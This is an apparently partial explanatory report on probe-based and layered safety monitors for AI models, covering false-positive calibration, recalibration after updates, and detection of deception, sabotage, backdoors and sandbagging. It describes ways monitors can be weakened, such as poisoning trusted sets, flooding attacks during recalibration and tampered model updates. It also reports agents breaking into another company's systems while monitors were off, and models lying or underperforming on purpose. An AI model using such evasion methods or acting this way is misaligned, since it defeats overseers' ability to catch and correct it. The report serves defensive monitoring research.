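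Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* compares these results with the first version from 2025:

| | 2025 version | 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals | 0.38% | 0.05% |
| Refusals per million exchanges | 3,800 | 500 |
| Extra computing cost | 23.7% | About 1% |

In the paper, 0.05% is the share of all queries that the system flagged, although Anthropic describes it as refusals of harmless queries. The paper's account of the test includes no check of how many of the 500 flagged queries were harmless, and some were presumably real requests for help with weapons. The figure is still useful as an upper limit, because even if all 500 were harmless, the false positive rate would be about 0.05%.

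The test was also a shadow deployment, which normally means a system scores live traffic without acting on it. Such a test can count the exchanges the system would have refused, but it can't show how users would have reacted. A user who gets a refusal may rephrase the question several times and trigger more refusals, or give up and use another service.

The mistakes also probably fall mostly on certain users. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the text classifiers did, so the second check may be especially helpful to scientists. The overall refusal rate doesn't show how often the combined system still refuses these harmless requests.

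Most of the improvement in refusals also seems to have come from something other than the probe. The researchers gave production refusal rates for four systems, including their own implementation of the earlier design:

| System | Computing cost (earlier design = 100) | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier design, with separate classifiers for prompts and replies | 100 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads the prompt and reply together | 150 | 0.038% |
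| Small classifier first, larger one second | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe first, then the combined score | 3.5 | 0.050% |

Refusals fell by 87% from the 0.38% published in 2025, and by about a third from the 0.073% for the earlier design in this table. Reading the prompt and reply together roughly halved refusals, and adding a small classifier as the first stage hardly changed them. Replacing that classifier with a probe raised refusals from 0.036% to 0.05%. The differences may partly reflect changes in traffic or in how strictly the researchers set the thresholds, but staging clearly reduced computing much more than it reduced refusals.

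### Where the computing savings came from

The cost of a two-stage monitor is easy to estimate. If running the second classifier on everything costs 1, the total is:

cost = c + e

Here c is the cost of the first stage and e is the share of traffic it passes on. The small classifier that Anthropic first used for screening cost about a third as much as the second classifier and passed on about 10% of exchanges. A probe costs almost nothing:

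| First stage | Cost of first stage | Share passed on | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 100% | 1.00 |
| Small classifier | 0.33 | 10% | 0.43 |
| Probe | About 0 | 5.5% | 0.055 |

With the small classifier, first-stage screening accounts for 0.33 of the total 0.43, or 77%, which matches the share that Cunningham and colleagues report. Sending fewer exchanges to the second stage would therefore have saved little. Replacing the classifier with a probe removed the screening overhead and cut the total by a factor of about eight.

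Staging accounts for less of the earlier savings. Moving from a single classifier to two text classifiers cut computing by a factor of 5.4, but the second-stage classifier was newer and would have cut it by a factor of three on its own. The first stage accounts for the remaining factor of about 1.8.

In offline tests, the researchers also found that a probe followed by the Haiku classifier caught more attacks than the Haiku classifier alone, at a hundredth of the cost. Since the Haiku classifier accounts for nearly all the cost, it must have checked only about 1% of exchanges. In production, the probe sent it 5.5% of exchanges, so the cost was closer to one-eighteenth. A developer who used the offline figure to plan computing capacity would have far too little.

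Anthropic calculated the 1% overhead for Claude Opus 4, which costs more to run than the Sonnet model in the refusal test. The second classifier costs the same whichever model it protects, so the overhead would be about 5% on a model that cost a fifth as much to run, if the same share of exchanges were passed to the classifier.

### OpenAI's four layers

A company that monitors agents can't always settle a suspicious case by reading one exchange. An agent that attacks a server may be out of control, or it may be doing what a cybersecurity test asked. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (29 October 2026) describes a longer sequence for such cases, with four layers before a human responds: activation probes, a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent and automated investigation.

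NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* and Diario TI's *OpenAI*, a Spanish-language account, give more detail about each layer:

- **Layer 0** consists of probes that OpenAI tuned to catch as many cases as possible, at the price of more false alarms.
- **Layer 1** is a language model that reads the agent's recent conversation, written reasoning and tool use. It looks for deception, unauthorised actions and attempts to manipulate evaluations.
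- **Layer 2** is an agent that can read the suspect's whole history, check the purpose of an evaluation, and run code in an isolated environment to examine the evidence.
- **Layer 3** applies to sensitive workloads. It compares the transcript with network logs and other technical records before deciding whether to alert a person.

Layer 2 has a security investigator, which looks for incidents that may require intervention, such as an agent escaping its isolated environment, and an alignment investigator, which looks for behaviour worth studying. Separating them makes sense because a false security alarm may interrupt a training run or call in a responder, while a false alignment alarm mostly wastes a researcher's time. The alignment investigator can therefore flag more doubtful cases.

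An invented example shows what four layers could achieve. Suppose OpenAI's agents carry out a million tasks, 10 of them unsafe, and each layer passes on 95% of the unsafe tasks it receives:

| After this layer | Share of harmless tasks passed on | Harmless tasks left | Unsafe tasks left | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probes | 5% | 50,000 | 9.5 | 0.02% |
| Model reviewer | 1% | 500 | 9.0 | 1.8% |
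| Investigative agent | 5% | 25 | 8.6 | 26% |
| Automated investigation | 20% | 5 | 8.1 | 62% |

People would receive about 13 alerts instead of 50,000, and most of them would be real. But the system would miss nearly two in 10 unsafe tasks, even though each layer misses only one in 20. Every added layer misses some unsafe tasks, so it has to remove enough false alarms to justify those misses.

### Checking what the probes miss

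OpenAI also sends a random 5% of the traffic that the probes don't flag to the model reviewer. According to Diario TI, OpenAI does this because it is still evaluating whether the probes can detect unfamiliar kinds of misalignment. Without the sample, a new kind of misbehaviour that the probes missed would never reach the later layers.

The sample is more useful for estimating how many unsafe cases the probes miss than for catching them. Each unsafe case that the probes miss has a 5% chance of being in the sample. If the probes miss 10, the chance that the sample contains at least one is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%. That chance reaches 95% only when the probes miss 59. If the reviewer finds three unsafe cases in the sample, the best estimate is that the probes missed about 60, but that estimate is too low if the reviewer overlooked other unsafe cases in the sample.

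If Anthropic added a 5% sample to its system, the second classifier would have to check 47,000 exchanges per million in addition to the 55,000 from the probe, nearly doubling its workload. A smaller sample would add less work but take longer to reveal a problem.

### The workloads that skip the probes

According to NDTV Profit, two kinds of traffic go straight to the model reviewer: reinforcement learning runs for OpenAI's most advanced models, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards, and the company's internal use of Codex, its coding agent. NDTV Profit gives the reason as "the sensitivity of the probes", which is ambiguous.

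Sensitive probes might flag so much of this traffic that screening it would save little. If the probes flagged 60% of agent activity, the reviewer would still check 62% of it once the random sample was included. OpenAI might then prefer to review everything and avoid the probes' misses. Alternatively, OpenAI may want to protect the probes, because a model could learn to misbehave in ways they don't detect if their alarms influenced training. This would explain the exception for training runs better than the one for Codex.

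OpenAI relies on transcript monitors instead of activations for some of its most important workloads, so it gives up the computing that probes would save there. If probes passed on 5.5% of this traffic for further review, as they do at Anthropic, reviewing all of it would take about 18 times as many checks as reviewing only what the probes passed on.

NDTV Profit reports that the reviewer checks these workloads after every turn and whenever an agent condenses its history to free up space, and that OpenAI is moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes. More frequent checks would shorten the time an agent has to cause damage but also give the reviewer more chances to raise a false alarm on the same task.

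OpenAI monitors a growing share of its work despite these drawbacks. Diario TI reports that the company monitors every reinforcement learning run, every evaluation and every environment with tool use for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, its flagship. It also monitors all internal Codex traffic. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, reports monitoring across most internal and external uses of its frontier models. Leaving traffic unmonitored is also risky. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during cybersecurity evaluations in which the monitors for misaligned behaviour were switched off.

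### Calling people at any hour

An agent can run all night, so somebody has to be available to respond. OpenAI's highest-priority alerts go to its security and training teams, and in one case in September a person began reviewing an alert within three minutes. People on call can handle far fewer false alarms than people working through a daily queue.

Suppose a company's agents carry out 100,000 tasks a day, and its responders will tolerate one unnecessary call a week. The monitor can then raise one false alarm per 700,000 tasks, a false positive rate of about 0.00014%. To show with 95% confidence that a monitor meets this limit, the company would need about 2.1 million independent harmless tasks with no false alarms. That is three weeks of traffic, or more if many of the tasks are similar.

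No probe tested so far has come close to this rate, so a company that wants to page people has to add other checks, as OpenAI does with its investigative agent and network logs. But these checks take time. If an agent can copy a password file in a minute, a 20-minute investigation will finish too late to prevent the theft, even if it raises few false alarms.

A way around this is to take cheaper actions sooner. The expected-cost rule gives each action its own threshold, since a mistaken warning costs far less than a mistaken call. The table applies the rule to each action separately, with invented costs and a loss of €50,000 from an undetected theft:

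| Action | Cost if the alarm is false | Share of the loss it prevents | Minimum probability that the case is unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a warning to the agent's context | €0.01 | 20% | 0.0001% |
| Pause the agent | €5 | 100% | 0.01% |
| Call a responder at night | €200 | 100% | 0.4% |

With these costs, a system could pause the agent at a probability of 0.01%, keep it paused during the later layers of review, and call a responder only if that review raised the probability above 0.4%. But the cost of a pause depends on the workload. An internal test can usually wait 20 minutes, but a customer using the coding assistant to repair a failing website may not be able to.

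## Recalibrating after the model or its traffic changes

A threshold gives the false positive rate the developer chose only while the model and its traffic stay as they were during calibration. Companies replace their models every few months, and users change what they ask for. If the false positive rate rises from 0.01% to 0.1%, reviewers who could barely keep up before will have ten times as many false alarms to review.

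### Why an update moves the false positive rate

A linear probe applies weights that it learned from one model's activations. An update changes the activations, but the weights stay the same. If it adds a vector d to an activation x, the new score is:

w·(x + d) + b = (w·x + b) + w·d

So the score moves by w·d. Suppose harmless scores follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and unsafe scores follow one with an average of 3 and the same width. A threshold of 2.33 flags 1% of harmless cases. If an update moves every score by the same amount, the results are:

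| | False positive rate | Detection rate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 1% | 75% | 0.98 |
| Every score rises by 1 | 9.2% | 95% | 0.98 |
| Every score falls by 1 | 0.04% | 37% | 0.98 |

AUROC doesn't change, because every pair of cases keeps its order. A developer who checked only AUROC would conclude that the monitor worked as before.

False positive rates are more sensitive to shifts in benign inputs' scores when the threshold is stricter. If those scores follow a bell curve, raising their mean by one standard deviation multiplies a 5% false positive rate by about five and a 0.01% rate by about 33.

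### Sixteen updates to open models

Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, measured this effect on real models. They trained linear probes to recognise harmful prompts and set each threshold to flag 1% of harmless ones. They then replaced the model with a later release without changing the probe or threshold. They tested 16 updates and repeated two of them on a second dataset, for a total of 18 tests.

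Six of the updates turned a base model, which only continues text, into an "instruct" version that follows instructions. Another replaced the base model Llama 3 8B with Llama 3.1 8B. The other nine were mostly updates to models that could already follow instructions. The table shows a selection:

| Update | False positive rate, multiple of old rate | Detection rate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, base to instruct | 17.4 | 40% → 79% | 0.917 → 0.911 |
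| Gemma 2 9B, base to instruct | 6.8 | 41% → 68% | 0.920 → 0.921 |
| Llama 3 8B to Llama 3.1 8B, base | 3.2 | 42% → 57% | 0.916 → 0.916 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, base to instruct | 1.6 | 37% → 43% | 0.909 → 0.913 |
| Phi-3 mini to Phi-3.5 mini, instruct | 1.2 | 73% → 74% | 0.978 → 0.977 |
| Mistral 7B instruct, v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.06 | 74% → 37% | 0.978 → 0.973 |

The false positive rate at least doubled in 10 of the 18 tests, fell by more than half in one, and changed by a smaller factor in the other seven. The largest rise was from 1.01% to 15.12%. (The 17.4 in the table is the average ratio over 1,000 ways of dividing the prompts, so it differs from the ratio of these two figures.) AUROC never changed by more than 0.0058.

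In all ten tests where false alarms at least doubled, the detection rate also rose. The second Mistral update is more worrying because the monitor raised fewer alarms and missed nearly two-thirds of harmful prompts.

Eight of the 11 large changes came from the first seven updates, which turned base models into instruct models. Shire and Kim don't conclude that this kind of update does more damage, because they also fed prompts to the two groups of models in different formats. Even the direction of a change can depend on how the probe reads the model. When Llama 3 8B Instruct was updated to Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, false positives more than doubled for a probe that averaged over the user's message but roughly halved for one that read the last token. The two probes' training settings were also chosen separately.

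A short fine-tuning run can also push a probe's false positive rate above its target. After Shire and Kim trained Mistral 7B for 25 steps on examples of safe behaviour, the rate at the worst-affected layer reached 21 times its target. The same amount of training on general instructions raised it to 1.6 times the target. Shire and Kim think safety training moves harmless prompts towards the side the probe classifies as harmful, though they ran each kind of training only once.

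After the Phi-3 update, the overall false positive rate rose by less than a fifth, but the probe flagged safe prompts that sound dangerous about 2.2 times as often as before. A developer should therefore measure the false positive rate on these hard negatives separately.

### Which checks notice the damage

Shire and Kim compared several checks that a developer could run after an update. They counted a change as damaging if the false positive rate at least doubled or halved. They tested probes at many layers across the first seven updates, which gave 156 combinations of update, dataset and layer.

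| Check | Damaging changes caught | Alarms on harmless changes |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC fell by at least 0.05, or below 0.70 | 1.9% | 0% |
| False positive rate estimated from the average and spread of harmless scores | 91.8% | 10.2% |
| Recount of harmless prompts above the threshold | 93.6% | 11.4% |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov test | 96.6% | 45.7% |

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, a general check for distribution shift, measures the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of the old and new scores. It can therefore raise an alarm when scores change only far below the threshold, where the change affects no decisions. The test caught the most damage, but it also raised alarms on nearly half of the harmless changes.

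The second check treats harmless scores as a bell curve and compares the share above the threshold before and after:

ratio = P(Z ≥ (T − μ₁)/σ₁) / P(Z ≥ (T − μ₀)/σ₀)

T is the threshold, Z is a standard normal variable, μ₀ and σ₀ are the mean and standard deviation before the update, and μ₁ and σ₁ are their values after it. With T at 2.33, an update that raises the mean from 0 to 0.5 and the standard deviation from 1 to 1.1 increases the estimated false positive rate from 1% to 4.8%.

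This estimate uses every score, so it needs fewer prompts than a recount, which depends on the few scores above the threshold. With 200 prompts, it separated damaging changes from harmless ones better than the recount did. But the estimate assumes a bell curve, which real scores don't follow exactly. When Shire and Kim artificially shifted all the scores, it raised false alarms on 43% of the harmless shifts.

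### Repairing the monitor, in order

The cheapest repair leaves the probe alone and moves the threshold:

1. Before any update, store a trusted set of harmless prompts similar to live traffic. Keep the prompts themselves, because their old scores say nothing about the new model. Store some labelled harmful prompts separately.
2. After each update, run the trusted set through the new model with the old probe. Use the same system prompt and formatting as the live service.
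3. Estimate the false positive rate at the live threshold by counting the prompts that score above it.
4. If the rate has moved, reset the threshold using the new scores.
5. Compare the scores of the labelled harmful prompts with those of the trusted set. Retrain the probe only if the ranking has become worse.

Shire and Kim tested the reset on nine of their 18 tests, using 1,000 harmless prompts each time. The average false positive rate returned to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target. The detection rate didn't always recover as well. For the Mistral base model's update, it was 40% before the update and 35% after the reset, and on the second dataset it fell from 71% to 63%. In the other tests it was close to its old level or higher.

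These experiments used open models of up to nine billion parameters and public collections of prompts, not a live service. Testing outside live services is common in this field. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 78 sources that present a monitoring approach or tool, and only nine of them evaluated it in live production.

If several teams use the monitor's scores, changing the threshold at every release can break their software. *Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production* (Berlin, 2026) proposes converting raw scores to a fixed scale on which 0.3 always means a 1% false positive rate, 0.5 means 0.1% and 0.7 means 0.01%. The developer refits the conversion on harmless cases at each release, so the other teams can keep their thresholds. On held-out credit-card transactions, the 1% setting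 flagged 1.02% of legitimate payments, and the 0.01% setting flagged 0.0093%. The conversion can therefore be accurate on similar data, but these transactions came from a random split of one dataset, which is an easier test than a new model.

### When the ranking itself gets worse

Some updates do damage the ranking. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) tested probes for four properties on two open models. Quantisation, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits, lowered AUROC by 0.05 or more in only 1.9% of tests. LoRA, which fine-tunes a model by training a small set of added weights, did so in 43%, and fine-tuning a quantised model did so in 54%. Probes for personal information were the most fragile, with drops this large in 57% of tests, compared with 8% for refusal-related probes.

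Shire and Kim saw much smaller falls after their own LoRA training and can't explain the difference. It may be partly because they used each probe's best layer, while Duan combined results from six layers.

The new activations usually still contain the information the probe needs. In a sample of Duan's tests, retraining the probe recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC. Duan also tried a repair that needs no labels. It runs the same prompts through the old and new models and fits a map from the new activations back to the old ones. This restored ranking by Duan's criteria in all 111 cases that needed repair. But when Shire and Kim tried two such maps, one left the false positive rate off target by a factor of more than 1.5 in all 27 tests, and the other did so in 13. After either repair, a developer still has to set the threshold again.

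Another approach is to make the probe less dependent on one model. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* describes each prompt by the angles between its activations and those of several hundred fixed reference prompts. Moving a probe to a new model then requires only running the reference prompts through that model, with no labels. On average, probes moved this way kept at least 85% of their AUROC advantage over chance. They also degraded less than ordinary probes after model updates. Even if a probe ranks prompts well on a new model, though, its old threshold may be wrong.

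### How many prompts the check needs

At a false positive rate of 1%, 10,000 harmless prompts should produce about 100 alarms. The standard deviation is √(10,000 × 0.01 × 0.99), or about 10, so the count will usually be between 80 and 120. If the rate doubles, the expected count is 200, which is easy to notice.

With 200 prompts, the developer can't reliably tell whether the alarm rate has doubled. The expected count is only two, rising to four if the rate doubles. Four or more alarms would occur 14% of the time even if nothing had changed, and two or fewer would occur 24% of the time if the rate had doubled.

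Berlin gives a general rule for the number of prompts:

n ≈ 4/(r²p)

Here p is the false positive rate and r is the acceptable relative error at about 95% confidence. For example, an r of 0.25 allows an error of 25% in either direction.

| False positive rate | Within 50% | Within 25% | Within 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,600 | 6,400 | 40,000 |
| 0.1% | 16,000 | 64,000 | 400,000 |
| 0.01% | 160,000 | 640,000 | 4,000,000 |

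Even a rough check against the coding assistant's false-alarm limit of 0.01% per session requires 160,000 harmless sessions, about five times the minimum for setting the first threshold.

The reset has the same sampling error. With 1,000 prompts and a 1% target, Shire and Kim put the standard deviation of the resulting false positive rate at about 0.31 percentage points, so a single reset could easily produce a rate of 0.5% or 1.5%. The rate they report is close to the target, but it is an average over 1,000 divisions of the data, and a developer has only one division to work with.

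### Why live traffic is a risky reference

Live traffic is plentiful and recent, but it includes attacks. Resetting the threshold to flag the same share of live requests as before means the monitor will miss some attacks whenever they exceed that share. For example, if it flags the top 100 of every 10,000 requests and 500 of the 10,000 are attacks, it can catch at most 100 of them, or 20%, however well it ranks requests.

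Shire and Kim tested this by raising the share of harmful prompts in the traffic from 1% to 5% across an update. A threshold reset to flag the same share of traffic as before detected only 21–23% of harmful prompts on one dataset and 31–32% on the other. When 25% of prompts were harmful, it detected under 7% of them on both datasets. An attacker could therefore weaken the monitor by sending many obvious attacks while the developer is recalibrating.

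The stored set also needs protection. With 1,000 prompts and a 1% target, the threshold sits at about the tenth-highest score. An attacker who replaces ten prompts with harmful ones that score very high will raise the threshold to their level. In Shire and Kim's tests, this cut detection to between 0.6% and 1.7%. The developer should restrict who can change the set and, as with the first calibration set, have somebody check the highest scores.

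A malicious supplier could tamper with the update. Shire and Kim trained altered models to lower the probe's scores for one category of harm at a time, across three categories. For one category, three of five attempts cut detection by at least 10 percentage points without setting off the AUROC check or the estimated-rate check. Testing on a secret set of 47 to 99 labelled harmful prompts per category revealed these attacks. Shire and Kim designed this test after seeing the attacks, and no attacker tried to get around it, but the result is a good reason to keep harmful prompts for every category the monitor is meant to detect.

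### Telling model changes from traffic changes

Most dashboards show the share of live requests that raise an alarm. In terms of the base rate π, the detection rate d and the false positive rate f, it is:

alarm rate = πd + (1 − π)f

Suppose the share of traffic that the monitor flags rises from 1% to about 2%. The same rise could mean that the false positive rate has doubled, or that it is still 1% but attacks have grown from almost none to 1.25% of traffic and the monitor is catching 80% of them.

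New harmless traffic can have a similar effect. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) set thresholds for several monitors to flag 1% of harmless prompts from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. The same thresholds flagged 2.0–3.6% of harmless prompts from LMSYS-Chat, another public collection, although the model hadn't changed. Thresholds set to flag 1% on LMSYS-Chat flagged only 0.2–0.5% on WildChat. Longer inputs can also raise the false-alarm rate, as they did for some of the Gemini probes.

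The trusted set helps separate these causes because its prompts stay the same. A developer could show its alarm rate beside the live one, along with the share of alarms that reviewers confirm:

| Cause | Live alarm rate | Trusted-set alarm rate | Confirmed share of alarms | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Update raises scores | Jumps at release | Jumps too | Usually falls | Reset the threshold |
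| Update lowers scores | Drops at release | Drops too | Often rises | Reset the threshold |
| New kinds of harmless request | Often rises, perhaps gradually | Stays the same | Falls | Add checked examples to the trusted set, then reset |
| More attacks | Rises, often in bursts | Stays the same | Rises | Leave the threshold alone and investigate |

If the trusted set goes through the same software as live requests, a change to the system prompt or the format of tool results will look like a model update. Recalibration therefore shouldn't depend only on new model releases. *Distribution-free false-alarm calibration and chance-corrected spatial evaluation for industrial anomaly detection* (2026) makes a similar recommendation for factory inspection, where a new camera, different lighting or a new material can be a reason to recalibrate.

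The causes of a change in the alarm rate are harder to separate when a new model also attracts new users. The developer can run the same sample of live requests through both the old and the new model. Any difference in the alarm rate between the two models must come from the update, and any difference between the old model's rate on this sample and its rate last month must come from the traffic.

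## How well such monitors catch unsafe behaviour

Recalibration keeps false alarms near the rate the developer chose, but it can't make a monitor catch behaviour that its signal doesn't reflect. The probes that Google and Anthropic built for live traffic look for users who want help with weapons or cyberattacks. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026* (2026) points out that both systems address misuse, but not models that misbehave without a malicious user.

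Most evidence about misbehaving models comes from experiments, and it depends heavily on how researchers obtained the unsafe cases. They can instruct a model to misbehave, train it to misbehave, or look for cases that arise unprompted. Instructed cases are the easiest to collect, but the instruction leaves traces in the activations, so a probe may detect the instruction instead of the misbehaviour.

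### Deception

In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, published the design that most later studies build on. According to *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026), they trained probes on models instructed to be honest or deceptive, then tested the probes in scenarios where a model deceived largely unprompted, such as one about insider trading. This is a harder and more useful test than using instructed lies for both training and testing.

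In the probe's simple training data, a prompt asks the model to pretend to be an honest or a dishonest person making statements about the world, and a true or false statement follows. The probe learns to separate the honest examples from the dishonest ones. The developer then sets the threshold so that 1% of ordinary chat exceeds it, but this doesn't limit false alarms on honest text about lying. For example, if a user asks the coding assistant to explain how a phishing email works, an honest answer might score much higher than a recipe would.

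*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) found that probes trained only on plain pairs of honest and deceptive text learned superficial differences and failed after trivial changes. Adding only four writing styles to the training data produced probes that also worked on unfamiliar styles.

The same study found that its probes detected the deceptive prompt, whether or not the deception succeeded. If a prompt tells a model to give a wrong answer and the model accidentally gives the right one, the probe still raises an alarm. Such a probe could help find models operating under deceptive instructions, but it can't establish that a particular answer is false. Good performance on instructed lies is also weak evidence that a probe will catch lies the model wasn't told to tell.

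A single probe may not be enough to catch all kinds of deception. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) trained probes on true and false statements and tested them on ten datasets of deceptive and honest replies by the open model Gemma 2 9B. It argues for separate probes for particular types of deception. Part of its comparison is a best case, because it reports whichever probe did best on each dataset, and a developer could only make that choice with labelled examples of the deception in question.

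Hollinsworth and colleagues tried to overcome the narrowness of the training data by collecting a much larger dataset of 163,016 transcripts of 28 kinds, including ordinary conversations, games that involve deception, and work by agents. To avoid the difficult question of what a model intends, they trained probes to detect "knowing falsehoods", which are statements the model believes to be false. The probes may therefore miss a model that misleads a user with carefully chosen true statements.

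Most of the transcripts end with a follow-up question, such as whether the assistant answered accurately. In use, the researchers add a question of this kind themselves, fill in both possible replies, and compare the probe's scores:

contrast = score of the reply that denies wrongdoing − score of the reply that admits it

Subtracting the admission's score from the denial's removes much of the effect of the subject matter. Suppose the probe scores an honest discussion of fraud at 0.8 with the denial and 0.7 with the admission, because the subject raises both scores. A lie about a recipe might score 0.6 with the denial and 0.1 with the admission. The denial's score alone would wrongly rank the honest discussion above the lie. The difference between the two scores is 0.1 for the honest discussion and 0.5 for the lie, so the lie correctly ranks higher.

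The most realistic lies in the study came from models developed in China, which often make false statements about politically sensitive subjects. Hollinsworth and colleagues asked these models 90 questions about such subjects, without instructing or training them to lie. All four probe designs reached an AUROC of at least 0.98 on every model except the smallest. But the test included only answers that another language model had judged clearly deceptive or fully truthful. Live traffic also contains evasive and partly true answers, on which the probes would probably do worse.

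### Sabotage and hidden goals

To study sabotage, Hollinsworth and colleagues gave an agent an ordinary task and, in some runs, also instructed it to do a hidden side task that the user hadn't requested. They used 700 runs across 14 scenarios from one set of simulations, SHADE-Arena, and 3,140 runs from another, BashArena. A language model marked the step where each agent began its side task. That step and all later ones counted as unsafe, and all other steps as harmless.

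The probes outperform text monitors at a 1% false positive rate, but both the false positive rate and the detection rate are per step. False alarms would therefore add up over a long task. A monitor may also catch a larger share of unsafe runs than of unsafe steps, because it needs to flag only one unsafe step to catch a run.

On BashArena's long runs, general follow-up questions caused false alarms, so the researchers asked instead whether the agent had taken actions towards a hidden side task. That question fits the experiment closely, but a developer who doesn't know what form sabotage will take may have to ask a vaguer one and accept more false alarms.

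The probes kept improving on SHADE-Arena as training data increased to about 153,000 examples, with no sign of levelling off. Almost every probe also did better on larger models. On the open model Kimi K3, though, performance depended on the probe's design. Averaging linear probes from several layers gave an AUROC of 0.89, while two designs that combine many tokens and layers reached 0.98.

The eight models that deny having a hidden goal were trained to behave this way. Cooney and colleagues, who built seven of them, had earlier found probes ineffective in this setting. Hollinsworth and colleagues' better results suggest that the activations may have contained the necessary information and the earlier probes failed to pick it up. The newer probes were weaker on two models with gender-related goals, with AUROCs of 0.81 and 0.83, and much weaker on one trained to underperform at maths.

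### Backdoored models

Hollinsworth and colleagues cite 2024 work by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic as an early sign that probes could catch sleeper agents, which are models with a harmful backdoor. Researchers trained in the backdoors and chose the triggers. This training may separate a model's normal and harmful modes more cleanly than anything that would develop by accident, so success on these models doesn't establish that a probe would find a naturally deceptive one.

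In later tests by Keenan and colleagues, a Mahalanobis detector that did well on a simple trigger was close to chance on a complex one. The detector had no labelled examples, so a trained probe might have done better, but the result shows that tests on simple triggers can greatly overstate how well a monitor works.

The model that promoted a fictional cloud provider only to enterprise customers had something very like a backdoor, triggered by the customer's tier. Hollinsworth and colleagues conclude from this case that a probe may find nothing while a model's harmful behaviour is inactive. A live monitor has an advantage over a tester because it runs on the request that contains the trigger.

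### Deliberate underperformance

Developers test models for dangerous abilities before deciding what safeguards they need. If a model deliberately does badly on these tests, which researchers call sandbagging, it could be released with too few safeguards. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has studied whether probes can detect sandbagging. In *White box control at UK AISI update on sandbagging*, Bloom and Cooney describe preliminary results for cases where the sandbagging was instructed, trained in or unprompted.

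The tests of instructed sandbagging began with Llama 3.1 8B, an open model. Researchers prompted it to imitate a much weaker model, and it did so subtly enough to surprise them. They counted an answer as sandbagging only if the model answered correctly without the prompt and incorrectly with it. Probes trained with Apollo's simple method performed very well on these tasks, mostly multiple-choice questions. A language model that read the model's written reasoning did worse as the questions became harder.

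The team then tested Llama 3.3 70B on hacking exercises, in which an agent uses a command line to find a hidden string of text. Telling the model to perform badly lowered its success rate from 46% to 26%. The probe's AUROC was 0.97 or 0.99, depending on how it combined token scores. With a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary chat, the better version caught 88% of the sandbagging cases and raised false alarms on 2% of honest runs.

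These figures look good, but they include only 17 sandbagging cases. The probe caught 15 of them (88%), which is compatible with a true detection rate anywhere from 64% to 99%. The false positive rate on the exercises was also twice the rate on the chat data used for calibration. Bloom and Cooney call their way of setting the threshold relatively unprincipled and say that the results depend on it.

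The text monitor had an AUROC of only 0.74 on the same exercises. The comparison favours the probe, because the researchers hid the sandbagging instruction from the text monitor. The agent had read the instruction, so traces of it could still reach the probe through the activations. A commenter on the post argued that this makes it hard to tell whether the probe detects sandbagging or just the instruction. A team member replied that it probably detected something like lying or wrongness, but acknowledged that they had no strong evidence.

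AISI's *Why we're working on white box control* reports that both kinds of monitor did worse with the larger model and the harder task. On hard tasks, an honest agent fails more often and may guess, which looks a lot like deliberate failure. Task difficulty doesn't fully explain the decline, since the probes also did worse on the 70B model when it answered simple multiple-choice questions.

AISI tested only two models, so it couldn't tell whether size or some other difference caused the decline. Hollinsworth and colleagues later found that probes generally improved as models grew. They used far more varied training data and read several layers, so the decline AISI saw may be due more to its simple probes than to model size.

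AISI also trained sandbagging into four versions of the 8B model by fine-tuning them with backdoors or password locks, which make a model's performance depend on something in the prompt. It trained new probes for each version. At a strict threshold, these caught considerably fewer cases than the earlier probes had with instructed sandbagging, although the drop varied between versions.

Hollinsworth and colleagues' probe also did poorly on a model trained to underperform at maths and deny it, with an AUROC of 0.63. They argue that the model may not have believed it had the hidden goal, in which case its denial wasn't a lie. When they first put an example of the hidden behaviour in the conversation, the AUROC rose to 0.93. This supports their explanation, but a developer looking for unknown misbehaviour would have no such example.

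Retraining can also reveal hidden ability. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* reports that training on a single correct demonstration consistently restored the full performance of sandbagging models. It sometimes also improved models that were not sandbagging, so an improvement can be a false alarm. The researchers recommend retraining for removing possible sandbagging rather than detecting it.

AISI used a transcript monitor to look for unprompted sandbagging. Claude Sonnet 4 read 2,700 records of agents taking AISI's own tests between January and March 2025 and flagged 12 of them (0.44%). Reviewers found that all 12 were false alarms.

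The monitor caught 84% of sandbagging in about 100 artificial transcripts. If it did equally well on real sandbagging, and the 2,700 records were independent, then finding no real cases would put the true rate below about 0.13% with 95% confidence. But the models in the artificial cases were instructed to be explicit about the flaws they added and to leave notes about their strategy. A model with a real reason to underperform would be unlikely to do either, so the 84% is probably too high and the 0.13% limit too low.

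### Unspoken awareness of being tested

A model that recognises a test may behave differently than it would in real use. Sometimes it mentions its suspicion in its written reasoning, where a transcript monitor can find it. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, looked for suspicions that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't written down. These cases arose unprompted, but awareness of a test isn't unsafe in itself.

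A natural-language autoencoder consists of two language models, which start as copies of the model under study. One turns an activation into a short description in words. The other has to rebuild the activation from that description alone. Training reduces the difference between the original and the reconstruction:

loss = ‖h − r(z)‖²

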